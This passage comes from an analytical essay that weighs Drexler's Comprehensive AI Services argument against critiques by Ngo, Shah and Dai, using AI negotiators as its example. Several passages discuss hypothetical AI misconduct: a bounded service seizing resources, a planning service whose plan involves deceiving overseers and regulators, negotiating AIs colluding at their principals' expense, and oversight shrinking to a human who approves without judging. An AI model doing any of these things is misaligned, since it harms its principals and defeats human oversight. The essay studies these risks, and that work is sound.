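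In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report in the light of large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

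But he kept his main conclusion. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than equally capable groups of task-focused agents. Developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through prompts and further training, so a model's general ability made it easier to specialise.

Language models also gave him new evidence that skills and goals can be separated, since they had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action. But he also found them "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act as a dangerous agent would.

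### The argument in premises

Applied to competition between negotiators, Drexler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and organisations want AI systems for the tasks they perform, and this remains true when they compete.
2. These tasks have limits in scope and time, or people can divide them into tasks that do.
3. A system can perform such a task with any degree of skill, including skill at adapting to an opponent, without goals that extend beyond the task.
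4. When the way a task ends affects later tasks, people can allow for this themselves and lose little payoff by doing so.
5. Services can together cover every task, including coordinating other services and developing new ones.
6. Competition therefore gives people little reason to build AGI agents.

Drexler argues for most of these premises directly. Premise 4, that people can allow for later consequences with little loss, is mostly implicit. He comes closest to stating it when he argues that people will keep strategic decisions, and when he suggests that a system's objective should include a penalty for side effects that people care about.

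The argument depends on this premise because a task's consequences can continue after the task ends. Drexler observes that remote and long-term effects contribute no value under a bounded objective, so a system with such an objective doesn't optimise for them. He presents this as a safety advantage, and it often is one. But for the same reason, an AI that negotiates for the monthly supplier and counts only the present month's payoff will accept 2, and the supplier will then get 2 a month from later buyers instead of 6.

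Translation makes this problem easy to miss because the best translation of one sentence rarely makes the next one harder, so a client loses nothing if the system has no goals for later sentences. In the supplier's case, however, the move that gets the best result this month is wrong for the firm over the longer term.

### Do defenders of agents infer goals from flexibility?

A negotiator can be flexible without having lasting goals, so a defender of agents would be wrong to infer that a good negotiator needs such goals because it has to be flexible. The seller in the bluffing example gained by updating on what the buyer said, without counting any later sale. Strong language models also bargained better than weak ones in tests where no negotiation affected the next.

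Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler before criticising it in 2019, comes close to this inference in one argument. He notes that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also needed similar faculties, combining them in one system might be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do. He says such a system would seem to be the sort of AGI people usually worry about, rather than a service.

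But learning new tasks quickly is a kind of flexibility, whereas much of the usual worry is about open-ended goals. A parts-buying agent that learned to negotiate office leases in an afternoon would be more useful and perhaps harder to predict, but it could still aim only for the best terms in its current negotiation. Ngo needs a further reason to think that such an agent would also have goals beyond its current task.

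He expects general AI to pursue open-ended goals because human beings, our only example of general intelligence, do so, but this argument is weak in this case. Shah replied that the history of technology is better evidence than the history of evolution. Bargaining programs also give some reason to doubt the analogy with people. CICERO, for example, adapted to the other players without having any goal that carried over to the next game.

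Shah shared Ngo's concern about flexibility. He thought that people can optimise in a way that lets them enter a new field and quickly do well in it, and that the classic fears about AGI agents were about this ability, though he said he didn't understand it well. But he also separated two questions that the debate often combines: whether advanced AI will consist of separate, transparent parts or a single integrated system, and whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals. He expected integrated systems to perform better, but thought they might still specialise in bounded tasks.

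Not everyone who argues for lasting goals makes this mistake. Those who argue from reputation are right that considering later negotiations has a real benefit, but it is an open question whether the AI or its principal has to consider them.

### Is Drexler's claim true by definition?

The opposite charge is that Drexler defines "AGI agent" so narrowly that every flexible negotiator counts as a service. If so, no negotiator's success could be evidence against his view.

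He invites this charge by saying that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. Comprehensive services include everything a general AI could do for someone, even building dangerous AGI agents. He writes that anyone who claims an AGI agent could provide a service outside that range either misunderstands the model or rejects it, perhaps because they think it isn't feasible.

His definitions do have this effect on negotiators. The table applies them to four versions of the parts buyer.

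| The buyer | Adapts during the talks | Has a cross-episode goal | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 25 cents a round, whatever the supplier does | No | No | Service |
| Reads the supplier and seeks the best price this month | Yes | No | Service |
| Reads the supplier and minimises the firm's spending over the year | Yes | Yes | Probably a service, since the task has a client and an end date |
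| Pursues profit indefinitely and by any means, and rewrites its own software | Yes | Yes | AGI agent |

Drexler openly allows throughout for services that are themselves agents, including adaptive ones that developers can upgrade, as long as they are stable and task-oriented. He says that agents with general intelligence are surely useful and counts them among the services. He also denies any bright line between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He argues against a particular kind of agent, so firms' use of flexible agents is no objection to his case.

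The third buyer has a cross-episode goal, but that goal has an end date, and the buyer doesn't modify itself. If buyers of this kind earned more than those that consider only the present month, critics would have shown that a cross-episode goal can be useful in the negotiator, but not that an AGI agent is useful. Drexler's supporters could not cite the same result as evidence that goals limited to a single negotiation are enough.

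So the charge is partly right. The claim that services can cover every task is close to true by definition, and it is little help in deciding what kind of negotiator a firm should use. But Drexler also claims that the services model doesn't sacrifice efficiency. That could be false, because a set of services might be able to do everything an AGI agent could do for a firm, but more slowly or at a lower profit.

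### Tasks that don't divide easily

Ngo's strongest objections are about efficiency. He sums them up as a dilemma: more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

He argued that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write his criticism, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. AI systems might still have internal parts, but he thought that requiring people to specify those parts, or even to understand how they communicate, would make the systems uncompetitive.

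Drexler replied, in an email that Shah published with his permission, that an agent's parts also have to work together. Whatever mechanism integrates skills inside an AGI agent should be available to a group of services too. Services can exchange information in forms that people can't read, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. He also expected few direct connections between fields as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek.

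Shah agreed with Ngo about performance. He thought that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, an integrated system would eventually do better than a structured collection of services on any particular task. He expected structured systems to come first on each task and integrated ones to replace them. Two years later, he still held this view, but only for situations like those the system had been trained on.

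Even if Shah and Ngo are right, a firm doesn't have to divide a negotiation among several models. A single model may well be best at interpreting a supplier's remarks, estimating its limit and wording a reply, and Drexler's definition allows one service to do all three. The firm only has to handle its interest in later negotiations separately, for example by penalizing the AI for a deal that would damage the firm's record.

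Ngo's objection matters more when the talks reveal what a deal will mean later. Suppose the parts buyer has dealt with one supplier for three years and notices that the supplier's answers about capacity have become evasive. This might mean the supplier is about to sign with a competitor, in which case preserving the relationship is worth less than the firm thinks. The buyer's impression may depend on dozens of small remarks, much as Ngo's depended on many conversations. The buyer could report the impression to the firm, but the report might leave out some of what it noticed.

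### Who coordinates the services?

Something also has to choose the services for a new task, combine them and check the results. Ngo thinks this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes, because complex plans take a long time to carry out and monitor. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

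Suppose the manufacturer has 100 parts buyers, each scored on one month at a time. Someone still has to set the charge for a damaged record, decide which introductions are worth paying for, and judge after a few years whether the policy worked. If managers do this, they have the long-term interest. If the firm gives the job to an AI and scores it on five years of spending, an AI again has the long-term interest, one level above the buyers.

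Shah answered that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. One might forecast the harm a damaged record would cause, another might propose a policy, and a third might look for faults in that policy. He agreed with Ngo that the real disagreement was over whether a coordinator built this way could compete with a unified one. He also suggested monitoring which services the coordinator used for which tasks, and limiting the information each service received.

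A time limit is a weaker safeguard for a coordinator than for a buyer. Ngo asked whether a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if it saw a way to do so. Shah said it would, but he hoped the service's time would run out before it could benefit from seizing and using many resources. That hope seems reasonable for a buyer with one month to agree on a price, but less so for a coordinator with five years.

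Ngo also doubted that people would keep making the strategic decisions. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the AI an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In the 2019 report, he says that highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, would pose particularly hard problems, and that people may well build them.

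Shah expected people to remain involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that they don't send him down a closed road. Since the AI would do most of the thinking, a human check need not slow a company down much. Ngo replied that the person would then only be holding a finger over a stop button, with the AI in the role of today's chief executives and people in the role of the board. Shah pointed out that we have much more control over chief executives than people fear we would have over a superintelligent AGI.

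They were partly answering different questions. As Shah says, if a human check takes an hour and the decision can wait a week, the company loses almost nothing by keeping the check. But a manager who approves every recommendation without being able to judge it is no longer weighing this year's profit against next year's, so the company could keep its payoff and still lose control of its long-term interest.

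### Long plans from short tasks

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, raised a different problem in his 2019 exchange with Shah. Shah had suggested dividing any long-term task between two bounded services: a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Together they would be generally intelligent, but Shah thought they would not seek power or try to preserve themselves.

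Dai asked why a time limit on the plan maker would make its plans safe. If someone asked it for a plan to cure cancer, the plan could still cause human extinction and include deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah conceded the point. The harmful subgoals would belong to the plan instead of the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, but couldn't really explain why.

The same could happen in bargaining. A supplier might give a planning service an hour to find its most profitable strategy for the next ten years. The plan might be to sell at a loss until its competitors close, mislead regulators about the reason, and then raise prices. A different AI could negotiate each month's sales, scored only on how well it followed that month's instructions. None of these negotiators would need a cross-episode goal, yet the firm would accept worse results for years to gain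 later.

This objection leaves Drexler's claim about competition intact and may support it, since it implies that bounded services can carry out a long-term strategy without an AGI agent. But it challenges the idea that bounding each service makes the whole system safe. Drexler accepts part of this, warning that groups of services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour and calling for more study of when this happens.

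Shah's main defence was that people can read a plan before anyone acts on it and compare it with a model of what humans approve of. They couldn't do this with an opaque AGI agent that didn't disclose its plans. Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry could remove the features that make the plans readable. Shah thought that the checks would become standard practice if they were easy enough, and that people would gain little by removing them.

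Dai also asked why someone couldn't make an AGI by connecting a plan maker to a plan executor and giving them internet access. Drexler argues that AGI agents are harder to build because everything has to fit inside a single, autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai didn't see why connecting the parts would add much difficulty. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and its actions would depend on what people asked the plan maker for.

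If the connected system isn't an AGI agent under this narrow definition, Drexler can still say that nobody needs one, but his conclusion is less reassuring about what people will build. Shah accepted that the combination didn't clearly solve any major problem. He also agreed with Dai that the difficulty of making an AGI from services was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

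### Can principals hold the long-term interest cheaply?

Drexler's argument about competition depends mainly on premise 4 once we separate adaptivity, cross-episode goals and open-ended goals. Critics can accept that skilled bargaining doesn't require lasting goals, and his supporters can accept that considering later episodes sometimes raises payoff. They would still disagree about whether a principal can consider those episodes with little effort.

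The loss from using a negotiator that counts only the present episode is the difference between its payoff over the whole series of negotiations and the payoff of an equally skilled negotiator that itself pursues the principal's long-term interest. The comparison assumes that the short-term negotiator works under the best instructions and charges its principal can devise.

Suppose the supplier has a clean record and usually gets 6. In a fraction *q* of months, the buyer offers only 2, but the talks make it clear that no other buyer will ever hear about the deal. An AI with a fixed charge still refuses, and the supplier averages 6(1 − *q*) a month. An AI that pursued the supplier's long-term interest itself would accept, adding 2*q* to that average. If *q* is 5%, the averages are 5.7 and 5.8, so the fixed charge costs the supplier less than 2% of its possible income. If *q* is 30%, the averages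 are 4.2 and 4.8, and it costs 12.5%.

A rule like the earlier one, which drops the charge for deals that later buyers won't see, could recover this loss. Premise 4 would fail if negotiations often revealed unforeseen consequences that the AI had no time to ask about, or if those consequences changed faster than people could revise their instructions. Drexler's view that strategy can wait may hold for annual supply contracts, but not for programs that complete thousands of negotiations an hour and whose reputations change just as fast.

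The monthly supplier experiment proposed earlier could test this by adding a third group of models, told to maximise the month's payoff minus a charge. A separate person or program would set the charge and could revise it between months but not during the talks. The experiment would need surprises that the charge doesn't cover, since without them the result would be almost guaranteed. If the models with the year-long instruction still earned much more than those with the charge, premise 4 would be false for that kind of bargaining.

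Keeping the long-term interest out of the negotiator may also make collusion less likely, which this comparison would miss. Drexler lists repeated decisions with visible actions among the conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, and he recommends using systems without memory, each making a single decision. Repetition and visibility also make a supplier's record valuable. A buyer's AI and a supplier's AI that both cared about later months could trade favours at their principals' expense, but an AI that cares only about this month has no reason to accept a favour promised for next month.

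If premise 4 were false, a firm would have a reason to use the third buyer in the table, whose goal covers a year, but not yet the fourth. With equal monthly payoffs and a discount factor of γ, the share of total value that comes after the first *T* months is γ^*T*. At γ = 0.9, less than 0.2% comes after five years, so the firm would gain almost nothing by giving its negotiator a horizon longer than that. At γ = 0.99, about 55% comes after five years, so a patient firm would want a much longer horizon or one that it renews every month. But even this firm could choose the horizon itself, and nothing in the calculation requires a negotiator that can rewrite its own software.
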